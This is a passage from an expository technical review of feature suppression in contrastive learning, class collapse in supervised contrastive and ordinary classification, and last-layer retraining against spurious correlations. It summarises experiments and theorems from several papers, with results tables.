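Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on the Trifeature pictures of coloured, textured shapes, each with different training settings. Encoders with a lower loss tended to have lower probe error for colour but higher error for shape and texture. Similarly, among seven encoders trained on photographs overlaid with handwritten digits, lower loss went with better decoding of the digit and worse decoding of the photographed object. Because the settings varied along with the loss, these correlations don't prove that reducing the loss made some features harder to decode, but they do show that a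 low loss is weak evidence that an encoder represents the features needed later.

### Datasets with competing features

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) measured suppression by controlling how much competing information the two views share. They mainly used SimCLR, a contrastive method that takes its negatives from the same batch.

Each image in one dataset had two handwritten digits on a canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. The small digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. After a ResNet-18 was trained on these images, linear classifiers were fitted to images with only one digit. The table gives the accuracy for the small digit, in per cent.

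| Width of the other digit | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | Supervised | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 16.5 |
| 40 | 98.3 | 96.2 | 99.2 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 87.5 | 96.5 | 99.2 | 16.6 |
| 60 | 24.9 | 88.5 | 99.1 | 16.6 |
| 70 | 19.8 | 74.5 | 99.1 | 16.9 |
| 80 | 20.3 | 39.9 | 99.0 | 16.5 |

The larger digit remained decodable with at least 97.7% accuracy throughout. The supervised results rule out that the small digit was too hard for the network to recognize. The large digit must be responsible for most of the fall in the small digit's decodability, because SimCLR still learned the small digit under random cropping when both digits were small. Cropping might still contribute by removing the small digit from one of the views, which would make it a less reliable cue.

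At a temperature of 0.2 and the largest size, the small digit ends up about 4 points above the untrained baseline. Training therefore added little decodability here, whereas in the supervised Trifeature experiments it reduced decodability.

For a second dataset, Chen and colleagues overlaid copies of a handwritten digit on each ImageNet photograph. They varied the number of distinct digits in the training set, which controls how well the digit identifies a photograph. As this number increased, the digit's class became more decodable and accuracy at classifying the photographed object fell sharply. The number of distinct digits had little effect on a network trained with ImageNet labels. Changing the batch size or adding layers between the encoder and the loss barely changed the trade-off.

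The third dataset, RandBit, most resembles the serial number. Chen and colleagues drew a random integer for each picture and added its binary digits as extra channels alongside red, green and blue. Augmentation altered the colour channels but left the extra ones unchanged. On handwritten digits, a few bits were enough to stop SimCLR learning anything useful about the picture. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits reduced probe accuracy to the level expected of an encoder that ignored the colour channels. Different contrastive losses, larger batches and a memory of earlier negatives did not prevent this.

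The random bits had little effect on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input and then reconstructs it. A plausible reason is that the bits contain no information about the handwritten digit, so they can't help reconstruct it. A network of the same size could therefore still represent the information in the picture, and the training objective determined whether it did.

Suppression by natural features can be less complete. In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) combined CIFAR-10 photographs with handwritten digits and probed encoders trained with SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which keeps a queue of earlier outputs as negatives. With SimCLR, probes recovered the digit with 99% accuracy and the photographed object with 10%, which is chance. With MoCo-v2, they recovered the digit with 98% accuracy and the object with 77%. On Trifeature, probes recovered shape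 with 44% accuracy for SimCLR and 85% for MoCo-v2, and recovered colour perfectly for both. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference reduces suppression.

### Why each bit doubles the batch

The effect of a few bits follows from counting negatives. If an encoder reads only k random bits, a negative has the same bits as the anchor with probability 1/2ᵏ. On average, m/2ᵏ negatives match. If the encoder separates all the others perfectly, its loss is about

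log(1 + m/2ᵏ)

With 1,023 negatives, the remaining loss is 6.9 with no bits, 3.5 with five, 0.7 with ten and 0.03 with 15. Learning about the picture can lower the loss by at most this amount. Each added bit halves the number of matching negatives, so keeping the remaining loss the same requires twice as many negatives. Keeping it at 0.7 with 30 bits would require more than a billion.

Chen and colleagues observed this saturation directly. They trained networks on images that contained only random bits, using only the part of the loss that spreads the outputs apart. This loss stopped improving after a few bits, and each further bit required an exponentially larger batch.

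The same calculation connects suppression to gradient starvation. The derivative of InfoNCE with respect to s⁺ is −(1 − p)/τ, where p is the probability of picking the positive. The factor 1 − p corresponds to q in the supervised loss and shrinks as the bits identify the positive. Unlike labels, the correct answers in contrastive learning depend on which negatives are in the batch, so researchers can restore the learning signal by choosing negatives that share the easy feature.

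### Temperature and hard negatives

A negative is *hard* if the encoder gives it a vector close to the anchor's. Lowering the temperature τ gives hard negatives more influence on the gradient. The derivative of the loss with respect to a negative's similarity sᵢ is proportional to e^(sᵢ/τ), so a negative with similarity 0.9 has 2.2 times the influence of one with similarity 0.5 when τ is 0.5, and about 3,000 times the influence when τ is 0.05. Sampling hard negatives more often also increases their influence, with a parameter β that sets how strongly to favour them.

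If an encoder relies on colour, its hardest negatives share the anchor's colour, so it can separate them from the anchor only by shape or texture. Colour is the most available of the three features in Trifeature, and Robinson and colleagues found the expected trade-off between it and the other two. When a high temperature or a small β made the task easier, probes decoded colour well but shape and texture poorly. A low temperature or a large β made shape and texture more decodable and colour less so.

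In the two-digit experiment, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 greatly improved accuracy for the small digit when the other digit was an intermediate size. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 88.5% when the other digit was 60 pixels wide, but was still only 39.9% at 80 pixels.

A second proposition by Robinson and colleagues explains why colour gets worse. If the anchor, the positive and all the negatives always share the same values of a set of features S, then, under the same assumptions as before, every encoder that minimises the limiting loss suppresses S. If S is colour, for example, the loss is lowest when the encoder spreads the pictures of each colour evenly over the whole sphere. The outputs then have the same distribution for every colour, which is the definition of suppression. Training that merely favours hard negatives approximately meets the condition of shared feature values,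 so it weakens colour without necessarily removing it.

Zhang and colleagues use this effect deliberately. They train one encoder, group its outputs into clusters, and train another encoder on negatives from the anchor's own cluster. If the first encoder clustered pictures by colour, the second has to use a different feature. Joining the outputs of all the encoders keeps the features the later ones lose. The drawback is that both training and using the representation require several encoders.

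### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues developed *implicit feature modification* to encourage new features without giving up old ones. The method alters the encoder's output vectors during training instead of the images. It moves the positive a distance ε directly away from the anchor and each negative the same distance directly towards it, because these directions raise the loss most. The modified loss is therefore InfoNCE with s⁺ − ε in place of s⁺ and sᵢ + ε in place of each sᵢ. Training minimises the average of the original and modified losses, and the modification adds almost no computation.

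In the earlier example with 255 negatives, a temperature of 0.1 and perfect use of one feature, 1 − p was 0.011. With ε = 0.1, the modified loss raises it to 0.079, so about seven times as much signal remains for other features. The average still includes the original loss so that the encoder keeps learning from the features it already uses.

On Trifeature, with ε = 0.1, the method made colour, shape and texture all more decodable at each of three temperatures, averaged over three runs, whereas changing the temperature alone trades some features off against others. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the method raised MoCo-v2's probe accuracy only from 80.4% to 81.1%. The smaller gain could mean that suppression is less severe in ordinary photographs with standard augmentations, or that the method is too weak to reverse it.

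The modification adds the same amount of similarity to every negative, so it doesn't target negatives that share the dominant feature. The encoder has more signal to learn from, but it could still use that signal to separate the examples further along the feature it already uses.

### When the embedding is too small

Features can compete for the limited number of dimensions in the output vector, or *embedding*. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly how they compete in a linear encoder, f(x) = Wx + b, with p output dimensions.

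In their model, each input is a sum of features along perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_K, plus noise. The class feature has strength φ₁ and the subclass feature has strength φ₂. Each input also contains one irrelevant feature, chosen at random from the other K − 2, whose strengths are φ₃ to φ_K. Each feature present has a random sign. In their example, the class separates dogs from cats, the subclass separates fluffy animals from the rest, and the irrelevant features are backgrounds such as grass or forest.

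The loss is the spectral contrastive loss, which is easier to analyse than InfoNCE:

−2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²]

As in InfoNCE, one term pulls two views of an example together and the other pushes different examples apart.

Theorem 5.1 applies when p is at most K. It uses the list

L = [1, φ₁², φ₂², φ₃²/(K − 2), …, φ_K²/(K − 2)]

All the entries after the first are variances of features. An irrelevant feature's variance is divided by K − 2 because the feature appears in only 1/(K − 2) of the inputs. If φ₁² is not among the p largest entries, then with high probability some minimum-loss encoder represents the class feature (Wv₁ ≠ 0), but the minimum-loss encoder with the smallest weights has Wv₁ = 0, so its output contains no information about the class.

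The input has far more dimensions than there are training examples, so some weights have no effect on the training loss and both encoders can exist. The encoder with the smallest weights sets the weights that have no effect to zero.

For example, let K = 4, p = 4, φ₁ = 0.8, φ₂ = 1 and φ₃ = 1.4. The class feature has variance 0.64, and φ₄ determines whether the encoder learns it.

| φ₄ | L | Four largest entries | Class feature |
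|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1, 0.64, 1, 0.98, 0.50 | 1, 1, 0.98, 0.64 | Learned |
| 1.3 | 1, 0.64, 1, 0.98, 0.845 | 1, 1, 0.98, 0.845 | Suppressed |

The switch happens where φ₄²/2 = 0.64, at φ₄ ≈ 1.13. The class feature is equally strong on both sides of this point, and it disappears from the embedding only because a background feature now varies more than it does. A fifth output dimension would let the embedding keep every feature, since K features need K + 1 dimensions.

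The theorem describes the solution with the smallest weights, but Xue and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent finds it. In simulations of the linear model, gradient descent behaved as predicted. The weights' alignment with v₁ dropped when an irrelevant feature's variance exceeded the class feature's, and when the two variances were equal, different runs could learn either feature. Xue and colleagues link the same preference for small weights to class collapse, the merging of subclasses in supervised contrastive learning.

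They also tested the effect of embedding size in ResNet-18. They added one random bit to each CIFAR-100 image and two to each CIFAR-10 image, and widened every layer of the network by increasing a parameter w.

| w | CIFAR-100, broad classes | CIFAR-100, subclasses | CIFAR-10, finer labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23.53% | 11.67% | 34.38% |
| 64 | 52.32% | 34.11% | 71.96% |
| 128 | 57.40% | 38.51% | 76.69% |

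The rise from 23.53% to 57.40% can't all be due to the larger embedding, because a wider network is more capable at every layer and would probably do better even without the random bits. A second experiment on CIFAR-10 helps to separate the two effects. Starting from w = 4, Xue and colleagues made only the last block of layers 16 times as wide, which gives the same embedding size as w = 64. Accuracy on the finer labels rose from 34.38% to 58.12%, about three fifths of the gain from widening the whole network. This is evidence that embedding size matters, though the wider last block also has more weights. A comparison without the random bits would show how much of the gain comes from reduced suppression.

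### What augmentation leaves in both views

A larger embedding doesn't always help. Theorem 5.4 assumes that K, the number of irrelevant features, grows faster than the square of the number of training examples, so almost certainly no two examples share an irrelevant feature. It also assumes that augmentation adds some noise to the class and subclass features but leaves the irrelevant feature intact. Under these conditions, the encoder with the smallest weights has Wv₁ = 0 however many outputs it has.

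The irrelevant feature here identifies each example and matches perfectly across views, whereas the class feature is shared by many examples and matches only approximately. When Xue and colleagues added random bits to handwritten digits, a larger embedding reduced suppression when there were few bits, but did not solve the problem with 15. They also cite earlier work on digits moving over coloured backgrounds, where a larger embedding did not restore the digit feature, and suppression was particularly strong when augmentation did not distort the colours.

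The theorem suggests disrupting the irrelevant feature as a remedy, and standard augmentations for photographs already do this. Two crops of a photograph usually have similar colours, so an encoder can match them by colour alone. Chen and colleagues point out that SimCLR learns object classes much worse unless augmentation also shifts the colours.

But an augmentation can also suppress a feature that someone will need later. If colours change at random between views, colour no longer helps to match them, and representing it does less to reduce the training loss. This would make it harder to tell apart bird species that differ mainly in colour. Choosing augmentations therefore requires some idea of which features will matter, even though the training uses no labels.

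### Pictures with captions

Models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, apply the contrastive loss to images and their captions, so the two views share only what the caption describes. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) argues that these models tend to represent objects better than attributes because captions carry less information than images. In a synthetic dataset, this tendency weakened as the researchers increased the information that image and caption shared.

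*SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that contrastive training makes poor use of fine details even when captions state them. To address this, it adds a linear layer to the image encoder and trains it to predict the caption's words. Each word then provides its own training signal, whether or not it helps to pick the right caption from the batch.

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) tested suppression with actual serial numbers in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. They drew a number across each image in handwritten digits and added the same number to the end of its captions. They fine-tuned CLIP on this data and trained VSE++, a smaller model, from scratch. The table shows how often each model ranked a correct caption first for a test image without a number. For the last two columns, training also used either implicit feature modification or a loss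 that reconstructs the caption's meaning from its embedding.

| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With feature modification | With caption reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 86.9% | 57.2% | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 63.8% | 13.6% | 23.4% | 18.9% |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 52.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 24.7% |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 42.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% |

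When the test images and captions also had numbers, both models matched them perfectly. Adding numbers to only the images or only the captions did little or no harm, so the numbers hurt performance because the images and captions shared them, not merely because they cluttered the data.

Feature modification helped CLIP but not VSE++. This fits how the method works, since CLIP already had other features to use, while VSE++ would have had to learn them from scratch. Reconstruction helped both, consistent with the variational autoencoder results, but neither method restored the original accuracy.

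Fine-tuning with numbers left CLIP worse at matching ordinary images than it had been before, so the model lost an ability rather than failing to learn it. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses "feature suppression" for a related effect, in which supervised fine-tuning weakens features the pretrained model had. Bleeker and colleagues measured retrieval, which depends on the final embeddings, so a probe on CLIP's earlier layers might still have found the missing features.

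Bleeker and colleagues also state a theorem that contrastive learning with several captions per image never produces a representation containing everything the captions describe. To prove it, they assume that training keeps only what the image shares with the current caption. The loss doesn't require this, and they acknowledge that it has no explicit term for discarding information. The experiments are better evidence for suppression than the theorem.

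Suppression is harder to establish when no numbers have been added to the data. CLIP produces very similar embeddings for images of a rabbit facing left and a rabbit facing right. Zhang and colleagues found that it averaged 20.0% accuracy on MMVP, a benchmark about visual differences of this kind, and scored 6.7% on both quantity and position questions. Their method, which trains several encoders on progressively harder negatives, raised the average to 32.6%. The improvement suggests that ordinary training had left some learnable features unused, although combining several encoders also makes the model larger, which may explain part of the gain.

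### Speech, emotion and the choice of negatives

The most direct recent test of which features a contrastive model needs is *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (Tonmoy, 2026). Tonmoy trained an audio encoder to match clips to captions, then added a large amount of speech to the training data. Accuracy rose from 13.3% to 89.4% at recognising spoken keywords but fell from 34.8% to 21.1% at recognising the speaker's emotion. In both tests, the model chose the label whose text embedding was closest to the clip's.

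According to Tonmoy, a contrastive model learns an attribute only if it needs that attribute to tell the correct match from the negatives. The added data was mostly single spoken words paired with their transcriptions. The word alone was enough to find the right transcription, so the model didn't need the tone of voice.

To test this, Tonmoy fine-tuned the model on two collections of emotional speech. The smaller had 7,442 clips of actors speaking twelve fixed sentences with different emotions, so the words alone could not identify the right caption. Fine-tuning on it raised emotion accuracy to 50.8%. The larger had 29,428 clips whose captions all named an emotion or an emotional sound but also described varied scenes, so a caption such as "a man yelling, ducks nearby" was easy to match by listening for ducks. Fine-tuning on this collection for the same number of passes changed emotion accuracy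 by less than 0.1 points.

These were single runs, and the emotion test used actors speaking fixed sentences, which may have favoured the smaller collection. Tonmoy therefore changed only the captions of the larger collection. Replacing its 25,392 distinct captions with 16 that described just the emotional tone raised emotion accuracy from 22.1% to 31.0%, averaged over three runs. Keyword accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.3%. On a test with improvised speech, emotion accuracy rose only from 20.4% to 22.3%.

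The recordings were identical, so the gain must come from the captions. But the new captions changed more than which negatives were hard. They describe only emotion, and training on 16 such captions is close to training an emotion classifier. A cleaner test would keep the original captions and choose negatives with similar scenes. Tonmoy tried this, and emotion accuracy was 22.2%, compared with 23.1% for random batches. Grouping similar scenes raised the average similarity of captions within a batch only from 0.65 to 0.71, so the model could probably still match most clips by details other than emotion.

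The word "only" in Tonmoy's explanation is also too strong as a claim about the loss, because Robinson and colleagues' first proposition allows an optimal encoder to represent either of two features when one would be enough. It is better supported as a description of what training tends to produce, though even then the evidence concerns how well the final embedding matches the names of emotions. Tonmoy found that using twice as many of the embedding's dimensions closed only 18% of the gap between the models before and after the speech data, but did not fit a probe for emotion to the embedding or to earlier layers.

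## Features that are learned and then lost during training

CLIP lost an ability it already had when it was fine-tuned on numbered images, but its training data had changed. A network can also learn a feature and then lose it while the data and the loss function stay the same. Probes trained at several points during training can reveal this, because their accuracy rises and then falls. Gradient starvation only slows the growth of a weight, so something else must cause the fall.

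### Class collapse

The clearest case is *class collapse* in supervised contrastive learning, where the encoder merges different kinds of example within a class. The method uses class labels to choose positive pairs, so any two pictures of dogs form a pair, even if only one dog is fluffy. Giving both dogs the same vector lowers the loss, although someone may later need to tell them apart.

Xue and colleagues define class collapse by the failure of a linear probe. Let y_sub be 1 for fluffy animals and −1 for the rest, and let f(x) be the embedding of a picture x. Exact class collapse occurs if, for every vector β,

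Pr(y_sub β·f(x) > 0) = 1/2

The probability is over new examples, not the training set. The condition means that no linear classifier can use the embeddings to predict fluffiness better than chance. Their analysis also covers the stronger condition that the embeddings have the same distribution whether or not the animal is fluffy, which is how Robinson and colleagues define suppression.

### Which solutions keep the subclass

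The theory uses the same linear encoder, f(x) = Wx + b, and spectral contrastive loss as their work on suppression, with the class feature along v₁ and the subclass feature along v₂. Here, however, the positive is any example from the same class.

Every encoder that minimises this loss gives all training examples of a class the same embedding (Proposition 4.2), because otherwise replacing each embedding with its class average would lower the loss. The term that pulls positives together depends only on those averages, so it would stay the same, while the term that pushes examples apart would fall.

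An encoder can collapse the subclasses of its training examples without collapsing those of new examples. When the input has far more dimensions than there are training examples, with high probability some minimum-loss encoder still lets a linear classifier predict the subclass of new examples almost perfectly (Theorem 4.3). With that many dimensions, there are directions in which every training example has the value zero because its random noise exactly cancels its subclass feature. A new example has different noise, which doesn't cancel the feature, so its subclass can be detected.

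An encoder that relies on this cancellation needs large weights, because with n examples, m augmented views of each and noise of strength σ, such a direction overlaps v₂ by only about σ/√(mn). The weights along that direction must be about √(mn)/σ for the subclass to noticeably affect the embedding. The minimum-loss encoder with the smallest weights does not use these directions. Theorem 4.4 shows that it has Wv₂ = 0, so it collapses new examples too, although it keeps the class feature.

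Theorem 4.4 assumes that the subclass feature averages zero across the data. Without this assumption, ‖Wv₂‖ is at most of order σ/√(mn) (Theorem 4.7), so the embedding may keep a trace of the subclass feature, but this trace shrinks as the amount of training data grows.

### Early learning and later loss

Gradient descent can learn the subclass feature before reaching any of these solutions. Let φ₁ be the strength of the class feature and μ the average of the subclass feature. By Theorem 4.5, if μ is not zero and 1 + μ² > φ₁², gradient descent from small random weights soon reaches a point where a linear classifier can predict the subclass almost perfectly within each class.

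This happens because the weights first grow along the direction in which the class averages are largest. If dogs and cats are both fairly fluffy on average, that direction includes fluffiness. Weights that amplify this shared average also amplify the differences in fluffiness between individual animals. The theorem therefore explains early learning only for subclass features with a large enough average, even though that average doesn't help separate the subclasses.

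The evidence that gradient descent later loses the feature is experimental, and no theorem shows it. In a simulation of the linear model, the four combinations of class and subclass formed separate groups by epoch 45. The two subclasses within each class then merged, and ‖Wv₂‖ fell. Xue and colleagues conjecture that the simplicity bias of gradient descent causes this unlearning, since the solution with the smallest weights is collapsed.

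They also examine the update to the weights, which is

W ← W + 4η(WM⁺ − WMWᵀWM)

Here η is the step size, M⁺ is the covariance of the class averages, and M is the covariance of all the training examples. The first term strengthens the weights in directions where the class averages are large. The second opposes growth in directions where individual examples vary, and it becomes stronger as the weights grow. In the simulation, the first term was larger early on, and ‖Wv₂‖ peaked almost exactly when the two terms became equal.

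Along v₁, the class averages account for all the variation except noise. Along v₂, individual examples vary more than the class averages do, so the second term has relatively more effect there. Once the two terms are about the same size overall, together they reduce the subclass feature. Xue and colleagues offer this as the outline of a possible proof.

The outline suggests that the loss itself explains much of the feature's removal. Any difference in fluffiness between the embeddings of two training dogs raises the loss, so gradient descent can lower the loss by removing that difference, even without a preference for small weights. Simplicity bias may still be needed to explain why new examples collapse too, since the encoder could instead use the training examples' noise to cancel the feature.

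The simulation is a poor test of that part of the conjecture. It had 2,000 input dimensions and 5,000 augmented views, whereas Theorem 4.3 requires far more dimensions than views. Solutions that keep the subclass for new examples probably did not exist in this setup, so the simulation could not test whether gradient descent would reach one of them or the collapsed solution.

### Two hundred epochs up, then down

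Xue and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 superclasses such as fish and flowers. They trained the network with the standard supervised contrastive loss, using only the superclass labels, and measured how well a linear classifier could predict the 100 classes from the embeddings of test images.

Subclass accuracy rose for about the first 200 epochs, reaching around 80% for some subclasses, then fell to a low level over the rest of the 1,000 epochs. Superclass accuracy never dropped, so someone who tracked only the training task would have missed the decline.

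With this loss, subclass accuracy after training was 26.11%. Each superclass contains five subclasses, so a classifier that used only superclass information could reach at most 20%. The network therefore retained a little information about the subclasses, although the collapse was severe.

A fall in probe accuracy can also mean that the network has moved a feature to different directions in its activations. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) tested for this in networks that learn one task after another. A linear transformation of the new activations restored most of the accuracy of probes for the first task, which means much of the apparent forgetting was a change in how the network encoded the information. Recovery was incomplete for all but one of the training methods, which suggests that some information was also lost. Relocation probably doesn't explain the drop on CIFAR-100, because the usual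 linear evaluation fits a new classifier at each checkpoint, which could detect the feature in its new directions.

### Combining the two contrastive losses

Supervised contrastive learning can lose the subclass, while unsupervised contrastive learning can suppress the class in favour of an irrelevant feature. Xue and colleagues show that a weighted sum of the two losses can keep both:

L = βL_supervised + (1 − β)L_unsupervised

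The supervised part of the loss ensures that the embedding represents the class feature, and the unsupervised part fills the remaining dimensions with the features that vary most across examples. Theorem 6.1 covers cases where each loss fails on its own but the subclass feature varies enough to fill one of those dimensions. In these cases, for any fixed β between 0 and 1, the minimum-loss encoder with the smallest weights represents both features. A subclass feature that varied less than the irrelevant ones could still be left out.

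The table gives their results on real images, some with added random bits that act as an irrelevant feature. The supervised weight β was 0.5 for the handwritten digits and 0.8 for CIFAR-100.

| Dataset and labels | Supervised loss | Unsupervised loss | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, subclasses | 26.11% | not reported | 41.37% |
| MNIST with random bits, digits | not reported | 61.21% | 79.37% |
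| CIFAR-100 with a random bit, subclasses | 28.13% | 34.11% | 35.72% |
| CIFAR-100 with a random bit, superclasses | 61.10% | 52.32% | 63.94% |

The first row shows that adding the unsupervised loss greatly reduces class collapse. It doesn't show whether the joint loss beats the unsupervised loss alone, and in the third row the joint loss is only 1.6 points better. Some of the improvement on handwritten digits is expected because the joint loss uses the digit labels during training and the unsupervised loss does not. The last two rows are the best evidence for the theorem, since the joint loss did better than either of its parts on both sets of labels.

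These theorems concern the spectral loss, which practitioners rarely use. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, analysed the more common softmax version. Let α be the weight on the unsupervised part, m the number of classes and τ the temperature. If each class has many examples, the embeddings that minimise the loss avoid class collapse exactly when

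α > m / (m − 1 + e^(m/((m−1)τ)))

With ten classes, the unsupervised part needs a weight of at least 0.80 at a temperature of 0.9, and 0.55 at a temperature of 0.5. At the commonly used temperature of 0.1, the minimum weight is only about 0.00015. The result applies to the embeddings of the training examples and requires only that they vary within each class, so this variation may not contain a useful feature.

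In one experiment, a ResNet-50 was trained on photographs in 100 classes, and linear classifiers were then fitted to its features for 11 other image datasets. Average accuracy was 68.00% with the supervised loss alone, 69.06% with the supervised and unsupervised losses weighted equally, and 63.06% with the unsupervised loss alone. The unsupervised loss alone produced by far the most variation within classes but the lowest accuracy, so more variation did not mean more useful features.

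The supervised loss caused a drop of only about one point here, compared with 15 on CIFAR-100. The researchers found almost no variation within classes at the output of a small network on top of the encoder, but they then removed that network and fitted the classifiers to the layer beneath it, which can keep features that the final embedding has lost. This may partly explain the smaller drop.

### An easy feature that fades as a better one arrives

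Ordinary supervised training can also raise a feature's decodability and then lower it. Hermann and Lampinen tracked this in their 32-bit task, where the easy feature agreed with the label 65% of the time and the XOR feature 90% of the time. Probe accuracy started at about 75% for the easy feature and at chance for the XOR feature.

The network learned the easy feature first. Averaged over five runs, the feature's decodability and the network's reliance on it both rose sharply early in training, then declined as the network learned the XOR, though not to chance.

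An ideal classifier would also follow the XOR whenever it disagrees with the easy feature, but it would still use the easy feature to set its confidence. It would give the label the XOR predicts a probability of 94% when the two agree and 83% when they disagree. The XOR's greater accuracy therefore explains the drop in reliance on the easy feature, but it doesn't fully explain the drop in decodability, because the best possible output still depends on that feature.

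*Complexity Matters* (2024), by contrast, reports that networks did not forget a misleading feature even after they had fully learned the intended one, and that they formed separate subnetworks for the two. The results may be compatible, since Hermann and Lampinen's easy feature also remained partly decodable. Separate subnetworks could protect the easy feature, because learning the intended feature would not require changing the easy feature's subnetwork.

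### Neural collapse on training and test data

Class collapse has a close counterpart in ordinary classification. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, further training often pulls the last-layer activations of each class towards a single point. This is part of *neural collapse*, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. The class averages also spread out evenly, and the network comes to assign each input to the class whose average is nearest to the input's activation.

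Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measure the first of these effects with a ratio:

E‖h(x) − μ_y‖² / E‖μᵢ − μ‖²

The ratio's numerator is the average squared distance between an example's activations and the average for its class, and its denominator is the average squared distance between the class averages and the overall average. A ratio of zero means complete collapse.

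They trained several image classifiers until the training loss was almost zero. The ratio usually came close to zero on the training images, but it never became negligible on the test images for any combination of network and dataset. When they enlarged the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ratio fell on test images and rose on training images. A measurement on training data is therefore a poor guide to what a probe could find in new data.

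Suppose test examples did collapse completely, so that a network trained to sort ten kinds of object into two groups of five sent every new picture to one of two points. No classifier reading those points could identify the ten kinds with more than 20% accuracy.

*On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) concluded that neural collapse carries over to test examples and new classes. Hui and colleagues disagree, partly because they define collapse differently. They count it as collapse only if the variation within each class vanishes as training continues on a training set of fixed size.

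They also tested whether collapse on the training set harms later learning. They trained a network to separate vehicles from animals, saved it at several stages, and then trained each saved version to recognise the eight original classes. The versions with more collapse did worse. This fits the idea that training had removed the finer distinctions, but the second stage of training changed the whole network, so the result does not measure what a probe could have decoded from the saved versions.

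A network can classify accurately without this loss of variation. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) added a term to the loss function that prevented neural collapse in a ResNet-18, and the network still generalised. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that gradient-based training on well-separated classes can produce both near-collapse on the training set and low test error, although near-collapse does not imply low test error.

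The similarity between related classes can also fade late in training, which is different from a loss of decodability for their broader category. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) compared the distances between ImageNet classes in a ResNet-50's activations with their distances in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. The correlation rose quickly in the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 midway through training and then declined in the top layers. But the network did not become worse at telling broad categories apart, because a picture identified as a tabby cat is also identified as an animal.

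Finer classes can remain decodable after a network is trained only on coarser labels. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The activations collapsed into five clusters by the usual measure, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. A linear probe trained with only these smaller clusters as labels identified the ten classes in test images with over 93% accuracy. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs.

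The ratio of within-class variation to between-class distance can approach zero while a probe still succeeds, because a probe needs only a small, consistent difference. Yang and colleagues did not find the smaller clusters in VGG, an older architecture, so these clusters do not always survive.

Subclasses also merge more readily when they are similar. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 CIFAR-100 superclasses, bicycles and motorcycles became mixed together, but both stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Subclasses stayed much better separated when the superclasses were made from random classes. Xue and colleagues used the natural superclasses, so some of the collapse they measured may be due to the subclasses' similarity. Separating this effect from that of the contrastive loss would require training the same network on the same labels with each loss, and probing it throughout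 training.

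## When the unused feature remains decodable

A network's hidden layers can keep a feature that its output ignores. Most of the experiments on simplicity bias and gradient starvation tested only outputs, so they could not show whether the hidden layers had kept the feature. One way to test this is to freeze the hidden layers and train a new last layer on their activations. If the new layer can classify by the ignored feature, the feature was already linearly decodable.

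### Refitting only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, ran this test on several datasets with known shortcuts, including Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background usually matches the bird. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird against the wrong background.

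They first trained a network in the usual way, starting from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They then discarded its last layer, froze the rest and fitted a new linear layer to held-out images with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. The background does not predict the type of bird in these images, so the new layer, which is in effect a linear probe for the label, can succeed only by using features of the bird.

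The table shows accuracy before and after refitting. The worst group is the combination of label and shortcut on which the network is least accurate. The last two datasets contain text, and for those the network was BERT, an older language model.

| Dataset and shortcut | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
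| CelebA hair colour, gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence contradict another?), negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (is a comment toxic?), mentions of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell because the averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer.

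The CelebA result suggests that spectral decoupling did not need to add information about hair colour to the hidden layers, because the hidden layers of an ordinarily trained network already held enough for a new last layer to reach 88.3%.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether training methods designed to resist shortcuts produce better hidden features. One such method, group DRO, uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group. On Waterbirds, it reached 90.6% worst-group accuracy, against 68.8% for standard training. With the last layer refitted, group DRO reached 90.0% and standard training 91.1%. Across six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, none of the specialised methods beat standard training by more than one or two points after refitting. The specialised methods' advantage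 came mostly from how the last layer weighted the features.

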